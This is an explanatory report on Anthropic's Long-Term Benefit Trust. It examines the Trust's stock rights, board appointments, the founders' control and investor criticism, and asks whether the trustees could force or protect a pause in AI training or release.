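# Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust and the Power to Pause AI Development

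## What the Long-Term Benefit Trust is and what a pause would mean

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust) is a body of up to five outside trustees who elect, and can remove, a majority of the directors of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. Anthropic created the Trust in 2023 to give people with no financial stake in the company a say in how it handles AI that it considers potentially catastrophic. A pause here means halting or delaying the training or deployment of a model for safety reasons. Whether the trustees could make Anthropic pause depends on several layers of company law, and on rules that changed when Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026.

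### Who runs Anthropic

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in February 2021 after disagreements over AI safety, according to Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025). Dario Amodei is chief executive and sits on the board. His sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists the other co-founders as Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. The board also has outside members, including Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, and a safety and risk committee of two directors, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

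The executives run the company from day to day, but they do not have final authority. Anthropic began its 2023 announcement of the Trust by describing how power is divided in an ordinary corporation. Stockholders elect the directors and can remove them. The directors, as a board, choose and oversee the chief executive, who hires and manages the staff. Stockholders can also sue directors who breach their fiduciary duties of care and loyalty, and companies often pay directors in stock. Because only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, all of these mechanisms push directors towards the stockholders' financial interests.

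An order to stop work on a model would travel down the same chain. Engineers stop a training run because their managers tell them to, and the managers answer to the chief executive. A board that disagrees with the chief executive can instruct or replace him by majority vote. Stockholders who disagree with the board can generally only change its members. The Trust is legally a stockholder, so it is at the opposite end of the chain from the engineers. In late 2023, an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed in TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* that the Trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* interprets the powers that Anthropic described to investors in 2026 the same way.

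A company's charter, formally its certificate of incorporation, determines which stockholders vote for which directors. It creates the corporation under state law, which for Anthropic is Delaware's, and defines each class of stock, the votes the class carries and its claim on the company's money. A charter can therefore separate ownership from control. The seven co-founders together own about 10% of the company, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), but since the listing a single special share has given them 50.1% of the general stockholder vote. On the first day of trading, The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) noted that buyers of the ordinary listed shares cannot outvote the founders or the Trust.

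### What a public benefit corporation is

Anthropic's charter also makes it a public benefit corporation, a form of for-profit company that Delaware and many other states recognise. The form exists because directors of an ordinary corporation run a legal risk when they put a public good ahead of their stockholders' money. In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter as an example. Musk's offer was so far above the advisers' valuation of the company that, by Gadinis's account, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought Musk the wrong person to police a public forum. Directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh such concerns.

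Delaware requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a specific public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, gives the company's public benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...".

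The duty to balance is weak in practice. In TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, from May 2024, Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, called the status "a flexibility, not a mandate" and said he knew of no way for the public to sue to enforce it. Stockholders can sue if they think the directors have struck the balance badly. But a Delaware public benefit corporation has to report to them on its public benefit only every other year, and need not publish the report, according to Head Topics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*. In the same article, Jill Fisch, a business law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, says people can disagree about what counts as socially responsible AI. There is also little experience to go on, because fewer than two dozen such companies trade publicly and the others are far smaller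 than Anthropic. La Nación gives the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade as examples.

The status therefore gives directors who want to pause some legal protection. Israel told TIME that stockholders would find it harder to sue a board that had put safety ahead of profit. The status doesn't give anyone outside the company a way to make the board do this. Directors who instead released the same model early could also argue that they had weighed the public interest, and only a stockholder could take them to court over it.

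### Why Anthropic added the Trust

Anthropic gave this gap as its reason for creating the Trust. Its argument began with externalities, the costs or benefits that a transaction imposes on people who never agreed to it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public has no contract to bargain over and so cannot charge the company for the risks it imposes. Anthropic thought that AI might create externalities on an unprecedented scale, from national security risks to threats to humanity as a whole, before law and custom caught up. Public benefit status made it lawful for directors to take those costs into account. Anthropic changed who elects the directors because that status did not make them answerable to the people who bore the costs or change their incentives.

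It did this with a new class of stock, Class T, which only the Trust holds. The Class T share lets the Trust elect and remove certain directors. These directors now fill a majority of the board's authorised seats, four of seven by the count in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), after a phase-in that began with one seat of five. The share has no vote on matters that go to stockholders generally and, under the terms of the listing, no economic rights. The 2023 version carried a very small financial claim and entitled the Trust to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly alter the company.

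The Trust is a purpose trust. An ordinary trust serves named beneficiaries, such as a family's children, who can go to court if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust serves an aim, and this one has the same aim as the company. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, outside lawyers who helped to draft the arrangement, explain who can enforce it. The Trust Agreement, a separate document that governs the trustees' powers and duties, gives that right to the company and to groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. The Trust thus gives people with no financial stake in Anthropic a vote on its directors, but the lawyers mention no right for the public to enforce it.

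In 2023, Anthropic wrote that it expected the board to make the consequential decisions and the trustees to focus on extreme events and long-range questions, not day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It never presented the Trust as an emergency brake. As an example of the trustees' role, it said they could ensure that the company's leaders had incentives to put careful checks of future models for catastrophic risks ahead of being first to market. It also called the structure an experiment and allowed large supermajorities of stockholders to change it without the trustees' consent.

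Morley and colleagues report that the founders are convinced Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. In a September 2026 essay quoted by NPR, Amodei made the related argument that holding back from the technology may hand it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. On this view, a pause would carry safety risks as well as lose money. A trustee who shared the view could oppose a pause in good faith, and nothing in the Trust's purpose would make that a breach of duty.

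### What a pause would stop

The word "pause" covers several quite different acts, and it helps to sort them by what actually stops.

The narrowest pause would halt a single training run, the long computation in which a model's internal parameters adjust to data. Staff would keep using the company's earlier models, customers would keep paying for them, and other runs would continue.

A company can also halt one category of training and continue the rest. For example, it might suspend every run above a certain amount of computing power, or all training in which models learn by operating real computer systems. Such a halt also covers runs not yet planned, so someone has to define the category and decide which new projects fall within it.

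Internal use is easier to overlook. A model the public has never seen can still write code and help with research inside the company. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving at about twice the previous rate. According to NPR, researchers attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's staff using AI tools. If that is right, keeping a model from customers while Anthropic's own researchers continue to use it would do little to slow development of the next one.

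The most visible kind of pause is withholding a model from public release, wholly or in part. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos in April 2026, after internal tests showed that the model could find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and web browsers. On 9 June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use with added safeguards, while the original Mythos remained limited to selected partners. The restriction paused only the public release of Mythos, since Anthropic had already trained the model and the partners kept using it.

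Delaying a release and halting training would cost Anthropic money in different ways. Israel told TIME that there is a clear economic advantage in having the best model on the market for longer, and that more time for testing brings more confidence that a launch is safe. A delayed release gives up some of that advantage for more confidence. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at about $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for computing and infrastructure, with $69.8 billion due within twelve months. Most of those payments would presumably still fall due if the company halted training, although it could use some of the machines to serve customers.

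In this report, a halt counts as a pause only if it is made for safety reasons. A company may also hold a model back because it is short of computing power or the product is not ready, and from outside such a delay can look just like a pause.

On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as it took to be confident they were safe. In the words NPR quotes, he did not say whether "deployment" includes use inside the company or who would judge whether that confidence was justified.

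### Forcing a pause and protecting one

Forcing a pause means making the company stop against the wishes of its management. If Amodei intended to start training a new model and the trustees considered its safeguards inadequate, they would need a majority of directors willing to order him to pause, or to appoint a chief executive who would. They might have to elect new directors to get that majority.

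Protecting a pause means keeping it in place when management has chosen it and others want it ended. Suppose Amodei has stopped the training run, and investors and some of his co-founders want a chief executive who will resume it. The trustees would need to keep the directors who support him on the board, despite pressure to replace them.

Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School described to NPR a dispute in which the Trust tries to force a pause. In his example, the question is whether to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, and the founders and employees ally against the Trust to neutralise its rights. Gadinis told NPR he thinks that agreement between the Trust and the founders helped Anthropic delay the release of Mythos, when the company felt it was ahead of its rivals. If they did agree, the Trust had no need to use its powers, so the delay is weak evidence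 that it could either force a pause or protect one.

The trustees could also go from protecting a pause to imposing one if Amodei changed his mind. If he halted a training run in March and wanted to resume it in May, trustees who had protected his pause in April would have to force him to continue it.

### Dates

- **February 2021.** Seven former OpenAI employees found Anthropic. The documents for its first investment round that year, the Series A, provide for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", the forerunner of the Trust.
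- **2023.** At the close of a later round, the Series C, Anthropic amends its charter to create the Class T stock that the Trust holds.
- **1 June 2026.** The company submits a confidential draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as Anthropic (2026) announced that day.
- **26 October 2026.** Anthropic files its public prospectus, which sets out the share structure that is to apply from the listing.
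- **19 November 2026.** Anthropic's Class A shares begin trading on Nasdaq.

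## Four views of what the Trust can do

Lawyers, critics and investors have reached very different conclusions about the Trust from much the same documents. Anthropic and the lawyers who designed the Trust describe it as a real check on the company. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, a website on the safety practices of AI companies, suspected that stockholders could disable it. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the founders hold the real control. Pension officials object to companies whose leaders are not accountable enough to shareholders. Some of these arguments date from 2023 and 2024 and concern a share structure that Anthropic replaced when it went public in November 2026.

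### A real check on the company

Anthropic argues that if only ordinary stockholders can remove directors, a director who puts caution ahead of returns risks losing the seat. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* proposed changing who votes on directors and leaving the rest of the system alone. The Trust would be "a different kind of stockholder", with the usual power over directors and no interest in the share price. On this reasoning, a director who votes to delay a profitable model can expect to keep the seat, because the trustees who control it gain nothing from an early release.

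The trustees would not need to give an order for this to work, because directors know who can replace them and will tend to take that into account well before anyone threatens to. Anthropic wrote that a majority of directors would answer to the Trust as well as to stockholders, and would therefore have a reason to balance the two. It also expected the board to benefit from the trustees' knowledge of fields such as AI safety and national security.

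John Morley, a Yale law professor, and David Berger and Amy Simmerman, partners at the law firm Wilson Sonsini, set out the legal case for the Trust in 2023. They disclose that they were Anthropic's outside counsel in designing and drafting it, so they knew its documents better than any outside critic could, but they were also defending their own work. Morley and colleagues stress that the Trust has to be both independent of the company and close to it. Anthropic picked the original trustees, but the trustees choose their own successors, much as the directors of a hospital do. They must first hear the views of the chief executive and the directors. They can also ask the company for information, because they could hardly judge its directors without knowing its affairs.

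One objection is that stockholders can change the Trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic and its lawyers acknowledged this and defended it. Anthropic wrote that the structure had to withstand attempts to get around it when the stakes were high, but that "it is also rare to get something like this right on the first try". It designed the stockholders' override to become harder to use over time because it expected to learn from experience and need fewer changes as its technology became more dangerous. Morley and colleagues call the override a "failsafe" that protects stockholders from the trustees.

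Anthropic gave a similar reason for letting the Trust's share of the board grow in stages. It argued that a young company often works best with few people to consult, but needs more checks as it matures and affects more of society. Having only one Trust-appointed director early on was therefore part of the plan, and critics who judged the Trust by its first years did so before it gained its main power. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that Anthropic announced on 14 April 2026 that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority.

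Anthropic's descriptions of the Trust have become firmer over time. In 2023 the company said it was not ready to present the Trust as an example for others. When Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, became a trustee in 2026, Anthropic described the Trust as "providing a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". Taken literally, a check on development would cover training as well as release.

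### Power that lasts as long as stockholders allow

Stein-Perlman made the opposing case in a May 2024 post, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, accepting that the Trust could elect directors but asking what could take that power away. Anthropic had said that "sufficiently large supermajorities" of stockholders could do so, but had not specified the threshold or published the Trust Agreement. A few big investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, might hold enough stock to reach the threshold easily.

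Stein-Perlman argued that the threat of a stockholder vote could be enough to keep trustees from acting against stockholders' interests. Trustees would have good reason to avoid any decision that they expected stockholders to answer by taking away their powers. If he is right, even a long period without an override is not evidence that the Trust is strong, since trustees who never opposed stockholders would never be overridden.

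He also thought Anthropic could easily publish a few percentages, so it was most likely withholding them because they would make the company look bad. One commenter suggested instead that the terms might be strong, and that Anthropic might fear investors would see in them a risk of turmoil like OpenAI's in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and he was back within days. Someone replied that the major investors presumably knew the terms already.

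Much of the discussion was about the word "powerless". One commenter objected that a power with legal and political limits is still a power, and would call the Trust powerless only if investors could easily stop it from doing its main job, for instance with a simple majority. The commenter put the chance of that below 5%, and added that nobody calls the US president powerless because Congress can override a veto. Another participant answered that a president whose opponents hold a disciplined supermajority does, in effect, have no veto. Both could be right, because they were describing different legislatures. For Anthropic, the equivalent question is how easily stockholders could assemble a supermajority and keep it together.

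The following month Stein-Perlman obtained the company's charter from the state of Delaware, and wrote in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024) that his concerns still stood "in some form". He reported that changing the Trust's rights in the charter required a stockholder vote and the approval of at least three quarters of the board. He called the threshold for the stockholder vote "pretty low" until November 2025, and did not know how hard it would be to reach after that because it depended on who controlled which kinds of stock. The charter would soon entitle the Trust to elect three of the five directors, and once it had done so, no such change could pass without the votes of at least two of them. He thought this would protect the Trust well against changes to the charter, but not necessarily against changes to the Trust Agreement, which he still could not see. He called finding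 nothing bad "a small positive update", but warned that he lacked the background to spot a well-hidden loophole.

His view shifted further in the comments under that post. He had worried that the clause letting the company and some long-standing stockholders enforce the Trust might be a way to subvert it. Someone independent then told him that such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the Trust breaks its own rules. He welcomed this but had not verified it.

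After trying to work out who held which shares, Stein-Perlman tentatively described the threshold for changing the Trust as "super reasonable". He still wanted Anthropic to publish the Trust Agreement, or at least to let someone he trusted read it in confidence and report any serious concerns. He also wanted Anthropic to commit to announcing major changes promptly, and he was troubled that the Trust had not replaced two trustees who had left. By June 2024, his main complaint was that Anthropic praised the Trust without giving outsiders a way to check whether the praise was deserved.

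Anthropic's staff said little publicly in reply. Stein-Perlman reported that Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at the company, expected it to publish more about its governance. Another commenter, who had asked Anthropic employees many times to clarify the company's commitments, wrote that they always said they could not and referred to its official publications. Anthropic eventually described its share structure in the public prospectus of October 2026.

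The suspicion persisted after Stein-Perlman's partial change of mind. On 1 June 2026, the day Anthropic submitted its draft prospectus, Fortune (2026) covered a paper that compared the company with OpenAI. At both, a body devoted to the mission controls a public benefit corporation, and the paper rates Anthropic's version as the better model. But it does not credit Anthropic with resolving the tension between mission and money, because a supermajority of investors could end the Trust, a power Fortune called a "kill switch".

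### Founders in control

Two days after Anthropic published its prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders would largely run the company indefinitely through their Class F share, and that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust. Stein-Perlman had earlier worried that large outside investors could overrule it.

The founders also manage the company, so trustees who wanted to stop a training run against Dario Amodei's wishes would be opposing a chief executive who, with six colleagues, directs just over half of the general stockholder vote. If Mowshowitz is right, the company's willingness to pause depends mainly on what those seven people want.

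Anthropic presents the founders' control as a protection for its mission. Its draft prospectus described the founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards" of that mission, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. The filing gave examples of Anthropic's commercial restraint. The company had limited access to Claude Mythos, and it had chosen not to develop image and video generators so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. The founders also pledged 80% of their personal equity to charitable causes. Founders can lose their place in the Founder LLC for reasons that include leaving the company or selling too many shares. A reader who trusts the founders more than a committee of outsiders could accept Mowshowitz's account of who holds control and still be reassured.

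Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, but with the reservation that it "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". A governance body can check whether the directors are competent and honest and whether the company follows its own rules. Judging whether a model is too dangerous to train further takes different knowledge and a readiness to act on it. The Trust's membership gives his remark some support. Paul Christiano, the initial trustee who had founded an AI alignment research group, left in April 2024, and Bernanke's expertise is in economics.

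He also found little in the prospectus to suggest that Anthropic would stop on its own. He reads the business plan as centered on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, and Anthropic says it will lose to its rivals without this. He expects Anthropic to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. But he thinks it will join the broader slowdown that Amodei has called for only if the rest of the industry does too.

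A prospectus is written for investors, however, and Mowshowitz thinks this one plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The founders may therefore be more prepared to pause than their filing suggests, but a pause would then be their choice and have little to do with the trustees.

### Too little accountability to investors

Investors have the opposite worry, that Anthropic's leaders are free to ignore them. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic's draft prospectus warned that the structure could lead to decisions that conflict with the company's financial interests, even in the long term, and that those decisions could reduce the value of the Class A shares.

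An investor who dislikes such terms can usually buy something else, but many pension funds cannot because they hold whatever is in a stock index. Mark Levine, the comptroller of New York City, oversees pension funds for more than 750,000 people. In October 2026 these funds had only about $7 million of exposure to Anthropic. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns* reports that a listing would increase this exposure, because the funds track the Russell 3000 index, which Anthropic's shares would enter. A spokesperson for Levine said the funds would then "automatically become long-term investors". Holders who cannot easily sell depend more than others on votes, courts and independent directors.

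Levine wrote to Amodei that month asking him to delay the listing. According to CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*, he wanted the company to address safety, governance and the pace of development first. Amodei had argued for slowing the industry, and Levine said the timetable of the share sale called for the same prudence. Anthropic went ahead, and its shares began trading five weeks after the letter became public.

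A letter to another company shows in more detail what such investors ask for. Before SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, went public, Levine, New York State comptroller Thomas DiNapoli, and Marcie Frost, head of the California public pension fund CalPERS, asked it to revise its plans. According to the NYC Comptroller's summary of the letter, they wanted one vote per share or a date on which the extra votes would expire, a board with a majority of independent directors, and different people as chair and chief executive. They also wanted SpaceX to drop a rule sending stockholders' claims to arbitration, and to have an independent committee review its dealings with Musk's other companies.

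Anthropic would meet only some of these demands. The founders' extra votes have no expiry date and begin to lapse only when two or fewer co-founders or their successors remain. The chair and the chief executive are different people, but they are sister and brother. The Trust also weakens one ordinary safeguard for investors. KSL reports that the Trust's power over the board makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempts it from having an independent committee to nominate directors. Anthropic has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

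The founders' departure would not make the company much more responsive to its investors. Once their special share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of directors serving three-year terms. Companies once favoured this arrangement to defend against hostile takeovers, because a buyer cannot replace the whole board at a single election. Most large US companies now elect every director each year, which makes them quicker to respond to stockholders.

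With so little voting power, stockholders have more reason to care about their right to sue. In June 2026 Kyle Seeley, head of stewardship at New York State's public pension fund, argued that Anthropic and OpenAI should not follow SpaceX to Texas. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026), some shareholder advocates prefer Delaware because its law protects access to the courts. Anthropic remains a Delaware company, as these advocates wanted.

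Investors can care about more than money, and some push companies to be more cautious. The Straits Times gives the example of Meta, which agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety. Activist shareholders had tried for years to raise the issue at its annual meetings, and the company had pushed back. A structure that protects Anthropic's leaders from stockholders who want faster releases also protects them from those who, like Levine, want the company to slow down.

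### Where the views part

The people who hold these views disagree about values as well, but much of the dispute turns on six questions of fact:

1. Can trustees who elect most of the directors get a training run stopped when the founders want it to continue?
2. Who can amend or end the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent, and did the listing make that easier?
3. Do the trustees learn about a dangerous model early enough to act?
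4. Who really chooses the trustees, and have they had the knowledge and independence to press for a pause?
5. Since Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause, what commitment is left for the trustees to enforce?
6. If management chose to pause and investors or some of the founders wanted to resume, could the Trust keep the pause in place?

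## Could trustees force a pause by choosing directors?

Trustees who wanted to stop a training run would first have to agree among themselves. They would then need four directors out of seven to order a pause, and a chief executive and staff who would carry it out. The trustees have strong legal power over the seats they fill, but the directors, the chief executive or the staff could still refuse.

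### How the trustees decide

The Trust Agreement sets the trustees' voting rule. Morley and colleagues describe five Voting Trustees and an Administrative Trustee, a Delaware trust institution whose narrow duties keep the Trust under Delaware law. Neither their account nor Anthropic's 2023 announcement gives the number of Voting Trustees who must agree to elect or remove a director. A simple majority is the usual default for an American trust with three or more trustees, but a trust agreement can require more.

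Empty seats make it harder for the trustees to agree. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, filled one of two vacancies in October 2026, according to UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*. The trust then had four trustees. Under a majority rule, three of the four would have to back a pause, so any two could block it.

The trustees would probably take their concern to Dario Amodei before voting on anything, since they also advise the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risk, as CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported. If he refused to pause, they would need a reason to act that fit the Trust's purpose, which includes pursuing profit as well as the mission. A commenter on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* asked whether this gives the trustees a duty to see that the company turns a profit. That reading seems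 too strong, but trustees who removed half the board to stop one run would want a record of how they had weighed the cost, in case the company or its long-standing stockholders sued.

The same commenter noticed that Class T stock could apparently be covered by the stockholders' voting agreement, a contract in which investors promise to vote in a certain way. If it was, someone else might be able to direct the Trust's vote. Companies usually end such agreements when they go public, so this was mainly a worry before November 2026.

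Trustees could reach a decision within days if they had been following a model's development, but they would probably need weeks if they first heard of the danger from a finished safety report.

### Electing and removing directors

Only the Trust votes on the Class T seats. Delaware law lets stockholders act by signing a written consent, without a meeting, unless the charter forbids it. If Anthropic's charter lets the Trust do this, the trustees could remove a director within hours.

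Trustees probably wouldn't need to give a reason for removing a director. In company law, "cause" for removing a director means something like fraud or serious neglect, and a disagreement over a training run would not qualify. Section 141(k) of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets stockholders remove directors with or without cause in most companies. Where one class of stock elects a director, only that class votes on removing the director without cause. Anthropic mentioned no requirement of cause when it described the Trust's removal power in 2023, and NDTV Profit mentions none in its summary of the prospectus.

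The main exception in section 141(k) is for staggered boards, whose directors stockholders can remove only for cause unless the charter provides otherwise. Anthropic is to have a staggered board with three-year terms once the founders' special share is gone. Unless the charter exempts the Class T directors, the trustees would then lose the power to remove a director over a disagreement. That would be about when Mowshowitz expects the Trust to start running the company.

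The trustees have no vote on the other seats, and Founder LLC can outvote everyone else on them. According to Libnanews's summary of the final prospectus, each of the seven founders has one vote in Founder LLC, and a majority normally decides. Amodei therefore needs three co-founders to vote with him to fill these seats.

### The seats the Trust could fill and the seats it filled

The Trust could at first elect one of Anthropic's five directors. It was to gain the right to elect two more as the company raised money or, failing that, as time passed. The charter set the last increase for 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came earlier. TIME, which had seen the incorporation documents, reported in May 2024 that the Trust's share would rise to two seats in July and three in November. The fundraising condition therefore gave the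 Trust the right to elect a majority in November 2024, two and a half years before the 2027 deadline.

The trustees were slow to use these rights. According to Stein-Perlman, they were due to elect their first director in September 2023. Anthropic announced their choice, Jay Kreps, chief executive of the data company Confluent, in late May 2024. Luke Muehlhauser of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy left the board at the same time, so it still had four members instead of the planned five. The Trust appointed a second director, Reed Hastings, a year later (Advanced Television, *Netflix's Hastings appointed to Anthropic board*, 2025). By then it had been entitled to two seats for ten months and to three seats for six months.

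| Date | Seats the Trust could fill | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | One of five | Planned date of the first election; no appointment |
| May 2024 | One of five | The Trust appoints Jay Kreps |
| July 2024 | Two of five | No appointment |
| November 2024 | Three of five | No appointment |
| May 2025 | Three of five | The Trust appoints Reed Hastings |
| 13 February 2026 | A majority | Chris Liddell joins; Anthropic does not say who chose him |
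| 14 April 2026 | Four of seven | The Trust appoints Vas Narasimhan; Anthropic announces a Trust-appointed majority |
| 22 May 2026 | Four of seven | Kreps resigns |

When Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic announced that Trust-appointed directors now made up a majority, seventeen months after the Trust gained the right to appoint one. This was hard to reconcile with the company's earlier announcements. A majority of the seven-member board is four, and Anthropic had publicly credited the Trust with only three directors: Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan. R&D World's *Anthropic's oversight trust just hit majority control* (2026) pointed out the discrepancy and noted that Anthropic had not identified the fourth.

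Commenters on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* came to think that Anthropic was more likely counting Daniela Amodei than Liddell, the former White House official who was the obvious candidate. One commenter said that her seat passed from ordinary stockholders to the Trust in November 2024 and that the trustees never replaced her, but could not recall a clear source for this.

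The order of events fits Liddell better than Daniela Amodei. If she had counted as a Trust director since November 2024, the Trust would have had three of the five directors when Hastings joined, and Anthropic could have announced a majority then. But Anthropic may have begun to count her only later, perhaps after the trustees formally re-elected her. If she holds a Trust seat, the Trust's majority depends on the company's president, who is also the chief executive's sister.

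Kreps left 38 days after the announcement, leaving a board of six. By one commenter's count, three of them owed their seats to the Trust. KSL's account of the October prospectus mentions Hastings, Liddell and Narasimhan as outside directors but no successor to Kreps. Anthropic's statement that Class T directors make up a majority of the *authorised* seats can be true while one of those seats is empty, but only directors in office can vote.

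The numbers matter because of two rules in the March 2025 charter. If the board tied, the chief executive had a second vote, unless he had a conflict of interest. For certain matters listed in a separate agreement with investors, the charter also allowed a requirement that either the preferred stockholders' own director or 61% of the board approve. Three of five directors, or 60%, would fall short. Anthropic had not published the investors' agreement, so outsiders could not tell whether dismissing the chief executive was one of those matters. The 61% rule applied only while preferred stockholders could elect a director. All five classes of stock in the listing are common stock, so the rule has probably lapsed.

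### Why trustees cannot instruct directors

Section 141(a) of the same Delaware statute places a company's business under the direction of its board. A stockholder can vote and sue, but cannot order the company to stop a training run. The statute allows a charter to provide otherwise, so Anthropic could have required the Trust's consent for training runs above a certain size. The Class T rights Anthropic described in 2023 include no such veto. According to Libnanews' account of the final prospectus, the Trust gives advice and appoints directors but does not set strategy in the board's place.

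The trustees also can't get around this by telling the directors how to vote. A director elected by one stockholder owes the same duties of care and loyalty as every other director, to the company and to its stockholders as a whole. A director who voted for a pause only because the trustees wanted it would have a weak defense if a stockholder sued. The defense would be much stronger if the director had studied the evidence and concluded that the run was dangerous, and Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation would help.

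Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, relied on these duties when he told investors that what happened at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. TIME concluded that directors chosen by the Trust could probably not do anything as drastic as OpenAI's board did. That overstates the legal limits on directors. Directors of ordinary companies owe the same duties and regularly dismiss chief executives, and courts rarely second-guess them if they were informed and had no conflict of interest. Under these duties, directors could not act as the trustees' delegates, but four who agreed with the trustees could still order a pause.

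TIME also concluded that the Trust's directors would in practice face much the same incentives as the rest of the board. TheWrap argued instead that these directors would not easily forget who had nominated them and why. Both had little evidence, because the Trust had at most one director on the board in 2023 and early 2024.

The appointments since then suggest that the threat of removal is weak. Hastings is a billionaire and Narasimhan runs a large drug company, so neither depends on a seat at Anthropic. If they voted against a pause, it would probably be because they thought it was a mistake, and threatening to replace them would not change their minds. The trustees have more influence when they choose a director, because they can ask how that person thinks about risk.

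None of the three directors publicly credited to the Trust made a career in AI safety. Stein-Perlman and others regretted this when Kreps replaced Muehlhauser. Narasimhan does have relevant experience, having overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines and vaccines in an industry where companies routinely hold back products until trials are complete. That experience might make him more willing to delay a release. It is weaker evidence that he would halt training, since drug companies continue developing a product while they test it.

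### A run the trustees want stopped

Suppose Anthropic is training a new model early in 2027. The trustees think its safeguards are inadequate, and Amodei wants to continue. The Trust can fill four of the board's seven seats, but one of those four, Kreps's old seat, is still empty. The three sitting Class T directors have heard the arguments and side with Amodei.

If the board voted now, it would reject a pause six to none. The trustees could fill the empty seat with someone who shares their concern, which would make the vote six to one. To win four to three, they would also have to replace all three sitting Class T directors with people who favour a pause. A pause that the other three directors oppose needs all four of the Trust's votes, because a three-three tie would defeat the motion even without a second vote for the chief executive.

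The four supporters could not commit their votes in advance. Their duty of care would require them to inform themselves first, and much of the information would come from managers who want the run to continue. If one of the four came to agree with the managers, the motion would fail.

The removals would also create problems. If Liddell holds the fourth Trust seat, the trustees would have to dismiss the lead independent director, Hastings, and both members of the safety and risk committee, Liddell and Narasimhan. To make the company safer, they would be removing the outside directors with the most responsibility for safety. If Daniela Amodei holds the seat, they would have to vote the company's president off its board. She would remain president, because the Trust cannot dismiss employees, and the founders would probably treat the vote as an attack on all of them.

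The trustees could also remove the three directors and leave all four seats empty. Under Delaware's default rule, a board needs a majority of its total number of directors present to do business, so the remaining three could not hold a valid meeting. This might block a large financing or acquisition, but it would not stop a training run that the board had already approved or left to management.

Finding new directors is likely to take longest. The Trust appointed its first director eight months late and took almost a year after that to appoint another. In an emergency the trustees could move much faster, but only if they had already vetted four willing candidates, and nobody has reported that they keep such a list. A split board would also have to hold a meeting, which normally takes days to call, because Delaware allows directors to act in writing only if they are unanimous. Since the listing,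 Anthropic has had to disclose the removal of a director within four business days, so employees, customers and investors would learn of the dispute before the new board had settled in.

If the trustees had director candidates ready, they might go from their own vote to a board resolution in one or two weeks. Without candidates, the process would probably take months, and the company might finish training the model first. The trustees could more easily force a delay to a public release, because they could start the process while the model was still in training.

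If the new majority halted one training run, Amodei could still start a similar one. If it halted a whole category of training instead, it would need technical advice on defining that category from someone other than the managers it was overruling.

If Amodei then complied, the trustees would have succeeded. If he refused, the same four directors could dismiss him as chief executive but could not remove him from the board, because general stockholders elect him. He would remain a director with the other founders' support, and the board would need a new chief executive whom the staff would follow.

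### OpenAI in November 2023

In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI fired the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. The board had the legal right to do so. Its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders and did not answer to them, a structure Altman had helped design.

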